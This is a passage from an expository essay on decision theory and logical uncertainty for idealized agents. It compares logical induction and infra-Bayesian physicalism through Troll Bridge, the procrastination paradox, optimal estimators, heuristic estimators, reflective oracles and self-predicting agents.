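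Demski conceded this weakness. He defended arguments about exploitation because they lead to so many properties that seem desirable for other reasons, and he said that a formal connection to more practical standards would be valuable. Without one, a reasoner can meet the criterion and still make bad decisions, or break it and lose nothing. For example, an agent that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever loses money only if someone trades with it, and an agent with a single well-defined task may never need the sentence.

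Kosoy's standard is also limited, because regret is defined only for an agent with a goal and an environment in which learning is possible. A mathematician wondering whether a conjecture is true may have no loss to minimize. Demski told Kosoy in 2019 that logical induction had greatly improved his understanding of how people form conjectures, whether or not it helped anyone build a better learner.

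In the same exchange, Kosoy doubted that logic has any meaningful connection to acting well. She could give natural models of how prediction helps an agent, but she knew of none for logic. Demski's interest in logic came partly from games between agents that, like FairBot, can read each other's source code.

Kosoy proposed a version of such games that needs no proofs. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's code. The programs run at the same time and must always have an answer ready. At each step, there is a small chance that the game ends and the current answers count. A program can start with the answer "stay silent", simulate its opponent, and then copy the opponent's answers. If both players submit such a program, both stay silent.

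We can use the prison sentences from the earlier example to see why confessing against the copying program is worse than staying silent. Suppose the game ends with probability 0.01 at each step, and the copying program needs five steps to get its first answer from the simulation. An opponent that always confesses goes free if the game ends during those five steps, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 0.049. Otherwise both players confess and serve two years. The opponent's expected sentence is about $0.951 \cdot 2 = 1.9$ years, compared with one year if it had stayed silent. Kosoy observed that if the chance of ending at each step is small enough, neither player can gain by switching from the copying program to another.

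Logic still has an advantage when a program is too slow to run, because only a proof can settle whether two programs agree on inputs that no computer can handle. Kosoy considered this argument and doubted that it would lead to a tractable method that outperforms a simpler approach without logic. An agent in Turing reinforcement learning could also run a proof checker like any other program, and learn from experience that claims whose proofs pass the check tend to be true. Proofs would then be a useful tool for the agent, and the definition of rationality wouldn't have to mention them.

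Kosoy acknowledged that logical induction had influenced her to move away from strict Bayesianism and towards incomplete hypotheses, although she didn't think logic was the important part of it.

### Troll Bridge

Demski uses "respecting logic" to mean giving probability 1 to whatever the agent can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. He thinks a decision theory should apply to agents that do this, and Troll Bridge is his main example of why this is difficult. *Troll Bridge* explains the results, which are due to Sam Eisenstat.

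An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, and the explosion is worth −10. In the simplest version, the agent relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of statements like "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff, wading if it finds nothing better. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument has four steps:

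1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved a payoff of 0 or +10 for crossing. It has then proved two different payoffs for an action that it does take, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.
4. The agent can prove this by repeating the first three steps. By Löb's theorem, $S$ then has a proof.

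The agent finds the proof and wades. Wading is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it wades because it is certain that the bridge would explode, which is strange because stepping onto the bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

Probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose the agent takes the action with the higher expected value and wades if there is a tie. It also follows what *Troll Bridge* calls the *chicken rule*: if it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. This rule prevents the agent from being certain that it won't take an action, which blocks the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If $S$ has a proof, the expected value of crossing is −10, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross. The bridge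 would then explode, so $S$ holds. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of $S$.

The agent wades even if the penalty for an explosion is tiny. If an explosion were worth −0.000001, crossing would be better as long as the chance of crossing safely was above about one in ten million. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that chooses by a logical inductor's conditional expectations and sometimes explores at random could cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. The article doesn't include a proof of this claim. If the claim is right, the agent gives up 10 points in nearly every later round while its beliefs meet the criterion that no trader can exploit them. The example therefore supports Kosoy's doubts about that criterion as a standard for agents.

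An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't have this problem. A troll could punish it for exploring, but if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it will correctly cross every time. Demski doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge because the outcome depends on the learner's starting beliefs, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first.

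A physicalist agent behaves like the learner. Let $c$ be a program that searches all proofs up to some length for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and suppose the troll blows up the bridge if $c$ finds one. The loss is 0 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for wading and 1 for an explosion. The agent gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that $c$ finds nothing and 0.01 to total uncertainty about $c$, and under both it is totally uncertain about its own action. Crossing scores $0.99 \cdot 0 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.01$ and wading scores 0.5, so the agent crosses. It would wade if the weight on total uncertainty were above 0.5, which is reasonable for an agent that doubts arithmetic that much.

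Suppose we try to make this agent respect logic by adding every theorem it finds to its hypotheses as a fact. Adding $S$ removes all the possibilities in which the agent crosses safely. But missing mass counts as zero loss, so the score of crossing can't get worse. It stays at 0.01, and the agent still crosses. Since the agent crosses even with a proof of $S$, the step from "$S$ has a proof" to "$S$ is true" fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. The protection against this argument comes from the same feature that can make a physicalist agent choose a bad action because it thought the action unlikely, so it depends on the agent staying uncertain about its own choice.

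Demski's own solution, which he had not yet constructed, would block the argument at the same step. He would give the agent separate expectations about what would happen if it crossed, which wouldn't have to follow from proofs. He had also argued that a bookmaker can exploit an agent if these expectations differ from its conditional expectations. The two kinds of expectation would therefore have to agree in situations that actually arise, and could differ only inside the proof's hypothetical reasoning.

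In the comments on Demski's post, Kosoy asked him for a simple scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it didn't respect logic. Demski said he had none and didn't want to claim that such an agent was defective. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed it. His remaining argument was that a theory that leaves out logical reasoning reveals less about how capable agents think, which is a reason to study agents that reason logically but not to build them.

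### The procrastination paradox

Demski also thought that logical induction allows agents to have goals that infra-Bayesianism excludes. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually and doesn't care when. If it trusts itself each day to press the button later, it may never press it, which is known as the *procrastination paradox*. No finite record of events can show that the button will never be pressed, so a program that reads the record cannot always determine whether the agent has failed. However, a formal sentence can express the goal, and a logical inductor can assign that sentence a probability.

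Demski sketched an argument that an agent choosing by a logical inductor's conditional probabilities would press the button. Suppose it never does. Then on each day, the probability that the button is ever pressed must be at least as high given that the agent waits as given that it presses the button now. The probability given pressing approaches 1, so the probability given waiting must too. This contradicts the fact that the probability of "the button is never pressed" stays above some positive number, since nothing ever refutes that sentence.

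Kosoy said she would be interested in a rigorous theorem to this effect. One difficulty is that if an agent never presses the button, the probability of pressing it today would approach 0. The conditional probability is then a ratio of two tiny numbers, and small errors in the prices could make it badly wrong. The agent could avoid this by exploring at random with a fixed probability each day, but then it would eventually press the button by accident. Demski was also less certain about an agent that always had something better to do in the meantime, and thought it might put off pressing the button forever.

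An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, as a physicalist agent does, seems to avoid the paradox. The policy "press on day $k$" has loss 0 for every $k$, and "never press" has loss 1. But Kosoy and Appel's agent acts for a fixed number of steps, so its goal can only be to have the button pressed before the last step. Their framework does not cover the original goal, which has no deadline.

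Kosoy wasn't convinced that a theory of rationality needs such goals, and she was sceptical of preferences that refer to an unlimited future. Demski replied that human values may be the limit of a long process of philosophical reflection, which people's opinions approach but no computation ever reaches. Kosoy could easily imagine instead that human values are more or less fixed, and that people reflect philosophically mainly for the effect on others. She placed little weight on arguments from human values in either direction.

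She said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a wider class of goals would convince her, but that logical induction wasn't such a theory. Demski agreed, although he suspected that a broader theory contains both.

### A market with two prices

Demski suggested that the broader theory might be a market with a gap between its buying and selling prices. Logical induction has only one price for each sentence, while a convex set of distributions already provides two. *Imprecise Probability I* explains that the buying price is the lowest probability the set allows for an event, and the selling price is the highest. For example, if the set allows probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45 that a program prints 1, the agent buys a ticket that pays $1 in that event for up to 30 cents and sells it for 45 cents or more.

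In the physicalist framework, this gap of 0.15 is also the largest probability that the program isn't running, if the physical world carries no information about the program.

Two prices for each event don't fully describe a convex set. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2, and the agent knows only that 0 is at least twice as likely as 1. The probability of 1 is then at most 1/3, and the probabilities of 0 and 2 can each be anything from 0 to 1. The distribution that gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 2 a probability of 2/3 respects these limits and those on pairs of outputs. But it gives 0 no probability, which contradicts what the agent knows. To express this knowledge, the market would also need prices for combined tickets, such as one that pays \$1 if the output is 0 and costs its owner \$2 if the output is 1.

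In 2021, Demski didn't know what mathematics could unify the two theories, and nobody appears to have published a unified theory since. Kosoy had earlier adapted logical induction's market to forecasting with incomplete hypotheses. Traders in her version enforce convex sets of distributions, but the market still settles on one distribution each day. She wasn't sure how important the method was, because a learning agent can more naturally minimize its worst-case loss directly.

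Eisenstat has come closer to a market with a gap. According to *market logic i*, he has privately formulated a version of logical induction that uses intuitionistic logic, in which "$\phi$ or not $\phi$" isn't automatically true. In the original market, traders can always exchange a share of $\phi$ and a share of "not $\phi$" for \$1, which forces the two prices towards a total of \$1. In Eisenstat's version, the total can be lower. If $\phi$ costs 30 cents and "not $\phi$" costs 55 cents, for example, the missing 15 cents corresponds to a range of probabilities for $\phi$ from 0.3 to 0.45. Conditioning on "$\phi$ or not $\phi$" restores ordinary probabilities. *market logic i* also sketches a market that doesn't assume any particular logic, but the sketch leaves some definitions unfinished, and each good has a single price.

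A successful construction would need a stricter criterion than logical induction's, because a market that buys every share for \$0 and sells every share for \$1 gives traders no chance to profit, yet its prices carry no information. The criterion would have to make the gaps between buying and selling prices narrow as evidence comes in. For a physicalist agent, it would also have to keep the gaps from narrowing too easily, since a program counts as running once the gap for its output has closed.

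## Other theories of logical uncertainty

The physicalist framework can represent any belief about a program's output, from an exact probability to total uncertainty, but it doesn't specify which belief an agent should start with. Logical induction is one way to choose a starting belief, and philosophers and computer scientists have developed others. Most of these theories produce exact probabilities. A physicalist agent can rarely use such theories unchanged, because assigning an exact probability to a program's output makes the program count as running.

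### Asking less of the reasoner

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the laws of probability should cover what a person considers possible, rather than what is logically possible. Someone who hasn't ruled out that the 87,653rd digit of π is 3 may then give that a positive probability, even if arithmetic rules it out. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild calls this a compelling response to the problem of logical omniscience.

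Daniel Garber made a similar idea precise in 1983. He added sentences of the form "$T$ implies $E$" to the agent's language and treated each one as a basic claim with no inner structure, so the laws of probability no longer settle whether it is true. He kept one requirement, which gives the word "implies" its meaning. Writing $I$ for "$T$ implies $E$",

$$P(T \text{ and } I \text{ and } E) = P(T \text{ and } I).$$

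Garber showed that an agent can meet this requirement and still be uncertain about which implications hold. He wanted to explain how Einstein's theory of gravity could gain support in 1915 from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The new information was that the theory implied this oddity. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2 and the implication 0.5, with a probability of 0.15 that both are true. Once the calculation confirms the implication, the theory's probability rises to $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$.

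The definition of $\Gamma$, the set of computational universes, takes program outputs as basic facts with no logic built in, much as Garber took implications. Garber wrote decades before Kosoy and Appel, so this comparison is based only on the two definitions.

In Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory, probabilities have to respect only the deductions that fit within a limited stock of sentences, which depends on the agent's resources. For example, an agent might give "$p$ prints 1" and "$q$ prints 1" a probability of 0.9 each and "$r$ prints 1" a probability of 0.5. This is acceptable as long as the agent hasn't considered that $r$ is the exclusive or of $p$ and $q$. Once it has, it must lower the probability for $r$ to 0.2 or less if it keeps the other two at 0.9.

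In all three proposals, an agent succeeds if it avoids the contradictions it is able to find. This can take little computation if the agent considers few sentences, but it puts almost no constraint on the probabilities. An agent could, for no reason, give a distant digit of π a 99% chance of being a 3 without breaking any of these rules. The proposals also treat the agent's own output as just another claim it can be uncertain about. A physicalist hypothesis already has this freedom in assigning probabilities, so the proposals explain why such beliefs can be coherent but don't help an agent choose among them.

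Lopez-Wild instead requires that a computer be able to calculate the agent's probabilities. This is a compromise between two positions. Jennifer Carr defends norms for ideal reasoners, arguing that norms for limited ones depend on somewhat arbitrary choices about which limitations to excuse. David Thorstad replies that the fixed features of a reasoner's mind, such as the capacity of its working memory, provide a principled basis for that choice. Lopez-Wild excuses only what no computer could do, so the same standard applies to every reasoner.

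Lopez-Wild's main result is a proof that, in a broad class of settings, no computable probabilities are only *finitely additive*, meaning that they add up for finitely many separate cases but not for infinitely many. An example of only finitely additive probabilities is a fair lottery over all whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. Lopez-Wild concludes that limited agents should follow the stricter rule that probabilities must also add up for infinitely many cases. The result does not affect Kosoy and Appel's finite sets, where the two rules are equivalent.

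This theory also doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of π. It ignores limits on time and memory, so an agent that could in principle calculate the $10^{100}$th digit must be as certain of it as an ideal reasoner.

### Judging a guess by its average error

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), written five years before physicalism, is centrally concerned with limits on computation time. It opens with a bet on a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend claims that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. Near a number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime, which gives a chance of 6.3% here. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and these facts multiply the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/11, so this estimate favors taking it, although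 the number is in fact 271 × 28,099 and the bettor loses.

A single bet can't show whether 24% was a good estimate, because the number is either prime or not. Kosoy therefore judges an estimator by its average error over many questions. Let $k$ measure the size of a question $x$, which someone draws at random from a distribution $D^k$, and let $f(x)$ be the true answer, 0 or 1. An estimator is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $k$. An efficient estimator $P$ is *optimal* if, for every efficient rival $Q$,

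$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D^k}\big[(P(x) - f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D^k}\big[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where the margin $\varepsilon(k)$ may depend on $Q$ but must become small as $k$ grows. This extends a fact from ordinary probability theory. If someone sees only part of the relevant information, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of all functions of what they see. Kosoy replaces "functions of what they see" with "functions they can compute quickly".

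Kosoy's simplest example uses a one-way function $g$, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone draws two random strings of bits, $x$ and $y$, and reveals $y$ and $g(x)$. The task is to give the probability that the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. If $g$ never gives two strings the same value, the revealed information determines the answer. But Kosoy proves that always answering 1/2 is optimal among fast programs. Its average squared error is 0.25, while always answering 0.7 has an error of $0.5 \cdot 0.3^2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.7^2 = 0.29$. A slow program that reversed $g$ would have no error, but the comparison excludes slow programs. The proof assumes that one-way functions of this kind exist, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

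Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Estimates for incompatible claims add, and estimates for suitably independent claims multiply. They are also calibrated, so among the many questions to which the estimator assigns probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, the proportion of "yes" answers approaches that range.

Finding an optimal estimator can take a lot of computation. Kosoy proves that one exists if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of them. For example, a program can multiply two random primes to generate a question about the last digit of the product's smaller prime factor, along with the answer. The estimator tests every program up to some length on these generated questions and uses the one with the smallest error. With programs of up to 20 bits, her construction would run about two million programs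 on 160,000 questions each, which is over 300 billion runs. Some other problems have an optimal estimator only if it receives a short hint for each problem size, and the hints may be uncomputable.

The theory also describes only the limit of large problems. Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002, so an optimal estimator for number plates would run the test. The theory doesn't determine the right estimate for a person who can use only mental arithmetic.

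Questions that depend on an estimator's own output cause no paradox. Suppose the answer to each question is 1 exactly when a particular estimator $P$ gives it a probability below 1/2. Then $P$ has a squared error of at least 0.25 on every question. But another efficient estimator can run $P$ and compute the correct answer, so $P$ is not optimal for this problem.

Kosoy also used these estimates to reason about false suppositions. Under some conditions, an optimal estimate of whether $L$ holds given $M$ is well defined even for questions where $M$ is false. This works only if it is hard enough to tell that $M$ is false, which resembles the physicalist requirement that an agent stay uncertain about its own action.

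If a physicalist hypothesis copied these estimates as exact probabilities, all the programs would be running. But calibration is a property of groups of questions, and a hypothesis can include a fact about a group without assigning probabilities to its members. Suppose an estimator assigns 0.9 to each of a hundred programs that print 0 or 1, and the agent believes that exactly 90 of them print 1. Its hypothesis can be total uncertainty over the computational universes in which this is true. If someone picks one of the programs at random, a bet that it prints 1 has an expected loss of 0.1. A bet on a program that the agent can't treat as a random choice still has a worst-case loss of 1. If the physical world carries no information about the programs, the bridge transform allows $\alpha$ to be the set of all these universes. The world then contains the total but no individual output, and none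 of the programs is running. This use of calibration isn't in Kosoy's paper, but it follows from the definitions of the two theories.

### Estimates that arguments can overturn

An optimal estimator's estimates don't have to come with reasons. Mathematicians often have reasons for believing a statement that fall short of a proof, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to make this kind of reasoning precise. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety.

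Their first example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we know nothing about how the primality of $x$ and $x+2$ are related, we can treat the two as independent and expect about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs, which is about 5,200 when $N$ is one million. But if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Much of the remaining gap is because the formula applies the density of primes near a million to smaller numbers, where primes are more common.

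The *presumption of independence* is the default of multiplying probabilities, which any argument that reveals a connection can overturn. For example, multiplying predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that their probabilities cover only uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone will find an argument like this.

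A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want its guesses to add up like expected values and to respect proofs. When no argument connects two quantities, the guess for their product should be the product of their guesses. Irrelevant arguments, and the order or repetition of arguments, should not affect the guess. They knew of no estimator with all these properties, and the best one they could construct sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

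They propose a simpler test case, estimating how often a logical circuit prints 1 when its inputs are random bits. In their example, three input bits lead to two AND gates, and the circuit prints the exclusive or of those gates. Treating every gate as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of being 1 and the output a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. But the AND gates share an input, and the circuit prints 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 0.25.

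We can build a circuit with these numbers and track the estimate as the arguments arrive. Let the input bits be $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and let $s$ be 1 if $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ. The first AND gate outputs 1 if $s = 1$ and at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1. The second outputs 1 if $s = 1$ and at least one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is 1. The last column of the table gives the range of probabilities for an agent that knows each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8 but assumes nothing about unknown correlations.

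| Connections noticed so far | Estimate that the circuit prints 1 | Range with unknown correlations left open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Both AND gates need $s = 1$ | 0.188 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Both AND gates also use $z_2$ | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| $s$ is 1 exactly when $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third step moves the estimate away from the true value of 0.25, although the argument behind it is valid. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, and say that someone who searches for misleading arguments can usually find some. The range always contains the true value and never widens as facts come in, but it can stay too wide to be useful. Before anyone notices a connection, an agent that judges by the worst case learns almost nothing from the range of 0 to 0.75, while the estimate at least gives it a definite guess.

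Heuristic estimates are most useful when nobody can run the program. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If we treat its outputs as independent random strings, there is about a 63% chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Checking every input would take $2^{256}$ runs. According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor would come to rely on heuristic arguments like this one only after observing that they lead to good predictions, and would not revise its probabilities just because it was shown one.

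Two works from 2024 continue this project. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls the subject "deductive estimation" and looks for a single framework that can evaluate a very large class of arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if an estimator gives 0.3 now but expects to give 0.5 after reading one more argument, it should already have raised its estimate. Kosoy has a similar condition, that an estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with anything an efficient program could calculate from the question. Her condition compares the estimates with the true answers, which a heuristic estimator usually doesn't have.

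In 2025, ARC changed its goal to something more concrete, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. Sampling works poorly for rare events. Christiano and colleagues note that distinguishing a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ would take about $2^{256}$ samples, while an argument about a circuit's structure might distinguish them quickly. ARC has since reported fairly general methods that compete with sampling on expected values of random products, but these are narrower than the general estimator sought in the 2022 paper.

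A physicalist hypothesis can't adopt the presumption of independence as a rule, because the presumption turns ignorance of a connection into an exact probability. An agent could still give some weight to a hypothesis that includes the presumption and the rest to one that leaves the correlation open. This would also represent the possibility that a later argument will reveal a correlation, which a heuristic estimator's probabilities leave out. How well this works depends on the weights, which neither theory determines.

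### Programs that contain their reasoner

All of these theories assume that the reasoner is separate from the computations it studies, which is false when two agents reason about each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. If both players are ordinary programs that can predict each other perfectly, there is no consistent outcome, because whichever player is about to lose would switch. The programs also can't predict each other by running each other, since neither would ever finish.

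Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem with an imaginary oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The question $(M, p)$ is whether program $M$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. A *reflective* oracle always answers "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

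A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $r$, the program prints 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $1 - r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "yes", which would make $1 - r$ equal 0. If $1 - r$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "no", which would make $1 - r$ equal 1. The only consistent value is $r = 1/2$. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once.

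An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected values of the two actions, between 0 and 1. It then asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and follows the answer. In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and let a win be worth 1. If the second player picks heads with probability $q$, the formula for the first player gives exactly $q$. If the first player picks heads with probability $h$, the formula for the second player gives $1 - h$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the first player would always pick heads, so the second would always pick tails and $q$ would be 0. The opposite case fails in the same way, so both players pick heads with probability 1/2.

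This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium and that, for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. The result depends on all the agents consulting the same oracle. In a game where two people only need to pick the same side of the road, the choice of oracle determines which side they pick.

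*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles for learning. A Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some probability to their actual strategies. Such a prior is hard to find when the other agents are Bayesian too. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma and consider only strategies that stay silent until some fixed round, or until the other player confesses, and confess from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also one of these strategies. But if we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, a player's best response may be a strategy that neither player considered.

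With a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a large class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class. They also show that when players don't know the rules of the game, a Bayesian agent may never learn to play well, because it avoids actions that might do lasting harm and so explores too little. But if every agent uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acting on it, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a longer version of this work, extends reflective oracles from programs that print 0 or 1 to programs with more possible outputs.

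No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach them through a series of partial oracles. At stage $k$, it answers the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, and checks that the answers are consistent so far. The answers converge, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reflective oracles as an excellent approach, but calls it a serious limitation that agents using them still have unlimited computing power. This leaves it unclear how such agents would reason about improving themselves.

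Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism are different responses to the problem that an agent can't describe a world that contains it. A reflective oracle makes the list of hypotheses rich enough to include the agent, but no program can compute the result. An infra-Bayesian agent uses simpler hypotheses that leave some details of the world unspecified. In Matching Pennies, both approaches lead to the same behaviour. An agent that has a private coin and is totally uncertain about an unrelated opponent tosses the coin and expects to lose half the time.

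The oracle's answers don't fit directly into $\Gamma$, because a computational universe assigns each program one definite output, while a program that consults the oracle may behave randomly. A hypothesis could include the oracle's coin tosses in the physical state, or use the partial oracles, which are ordinary programs with definite outputs. In either case, adopting the oracle's exact probabilities as beliefs about other programs would make those programs count as running. Using these probabilities for the agent's own action would be worse, because supposing an unlikely action makes its loss look small. Agents with a reflective oracle avoid this problem because they compare the outcomes of each action without weighting them by the probability of taking it.

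### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work studies agents that explicitly predict their own behaviour. Much of it starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is uncertain only about its environment, while Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions and plans only one step ahead, choosing the action that looks best if it later acts as predicted.

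This makes Self-AIXI's choices depend on its predictions of its own behavior. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or start a project that gives a reward of 3 if the agent finishes it. If the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of finishing, the project's expected reward is 0.6, so it takes the 1 and never learns whether it would have finished. A physicalist agent would compare whole policies, including "start and finish", and start the project.

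Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend self-prediction to worlds with many agents. Each agent has beliefs about universes that include itself, so what it learns about its own actions can be evidence about other agents. The agents follow *evidential decision theory*, choosing the action given which they expect the best outcome. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a version of these agents whose hypotheses include every computable universe and the agents themselves.

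The two prisoners from earlier each serve one year if both stay silent and two if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves three. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.8 to universes in which the other prisoner always acts as it does. In the rest, the other prisoner confesses with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. If the agent's own action is equally likely in both kinds of universe, then given that the agent stays silent, the other is silent with probability 0.9. Its expected sentence is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 3 = 1.2$ years, compared with $0.9 \cdot 2 = 1.8$ years for confessing, so it stays silent.

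A physicalist agent can reach the same decision without forecasting its own action. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that the other prisoner runs the same code and 0.2 to the hypothesis that the other prisoner runs an unrelated program, about which the agent is totally uncertain. Silence scores $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 3 = 1.4$ and confessing scores $0.8 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 2$.

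The two agents choose differently if the physicalist agent adopts the evidential agent's forecast of its own action. Suppose the forecast gives silence a probability of exactly 0.9. The evidential agent divides by the probability of each action, so its expected sentences remain 1.2 years for silence and 1.8 years for confessing, and it stays silent. The physicalist agent has the same beliefs but doesn't divide, so silence scores $0.9 \cdot 1.2 = 1.08$ and confessing scores $0.1 \cdot 1.8 = 0.18$. It confesses because the lower score is better.

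Another result of Meulemans and colleagues carries over more easily. They prove that a prior favouring simple universes always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. If a physicalist prior also favours simple hypotheses, it should give extra weight to those in which the other prisoner runs the agent's code. The agent can then expect both prisoners to act alike while staying totally uncertain about what either will do.

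## Languages and priors for hypotheses about programs

A prior that favours simple hypotheses needs a language for writing them, because it measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of its description. The most direct description of a belief about programs is a table with a probability for every computational universe. For ten programs that print 0 or 1, the table has 1,024 rows, and each additional program doubles the number of rows. A belief with Knightian uncertainty takes even more space, because it is a set of such tables.

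Most hypotheses have no short description in any language. There are only about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so a language can describe at most that many hypotheses in 20 bits or fewer. A useful language has short strings for the hypotheses that an agent is likely to need. For example, the hypothesis that a hundred programs all print the same symbol takes a few words in English, but more than $10^{30}$ rows in a table that lists every combination of outputs.

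Kosoy told Filan that the original physicalist article doesn't define a simplicity prior. She thought one would not be hard to construct, and suggested modeling it on one of her older constructions.

### Programs that consult an oracle

The older construction appears in *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* and extends Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's programs can toss coins, and a program of $\ell$ bits has a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. Kosoy replaces these programs with *oracle machines*, which can also ask an outside source, the oracle, numbered yes-or-no questions. The coins are fair, but the agent assigns no probabilities to the oracle's answers, which the article calls "Knightian coin flips".

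If we fix all the oracle's answers in advance, a machine $M$ produces a single probability distribution. Write $K$ for the set of questions that get the answer "yes" and $\mu_M^K$ for the resulting distribution. The hypothesis that belongs to $M$ is

$$\Phi_M = \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{K \sim \xi}\big[\mu_M^K\big] \;:\; \xi \text{ any probability distribution over sets of answers} \,\big\}.$$

For example, suppose a machine tosses two coins. It prints 1 if both show heads, prints 0 if both show tails, and otherwise asks the oracle question 1 and prints the answer. Its hypothesis is that the output is 1 with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. In the physicalist framework, with an uninformative physical world, the probability that a program with this range fails to run can be at most 1/2, which is also the probability that the machine consults the oracle.

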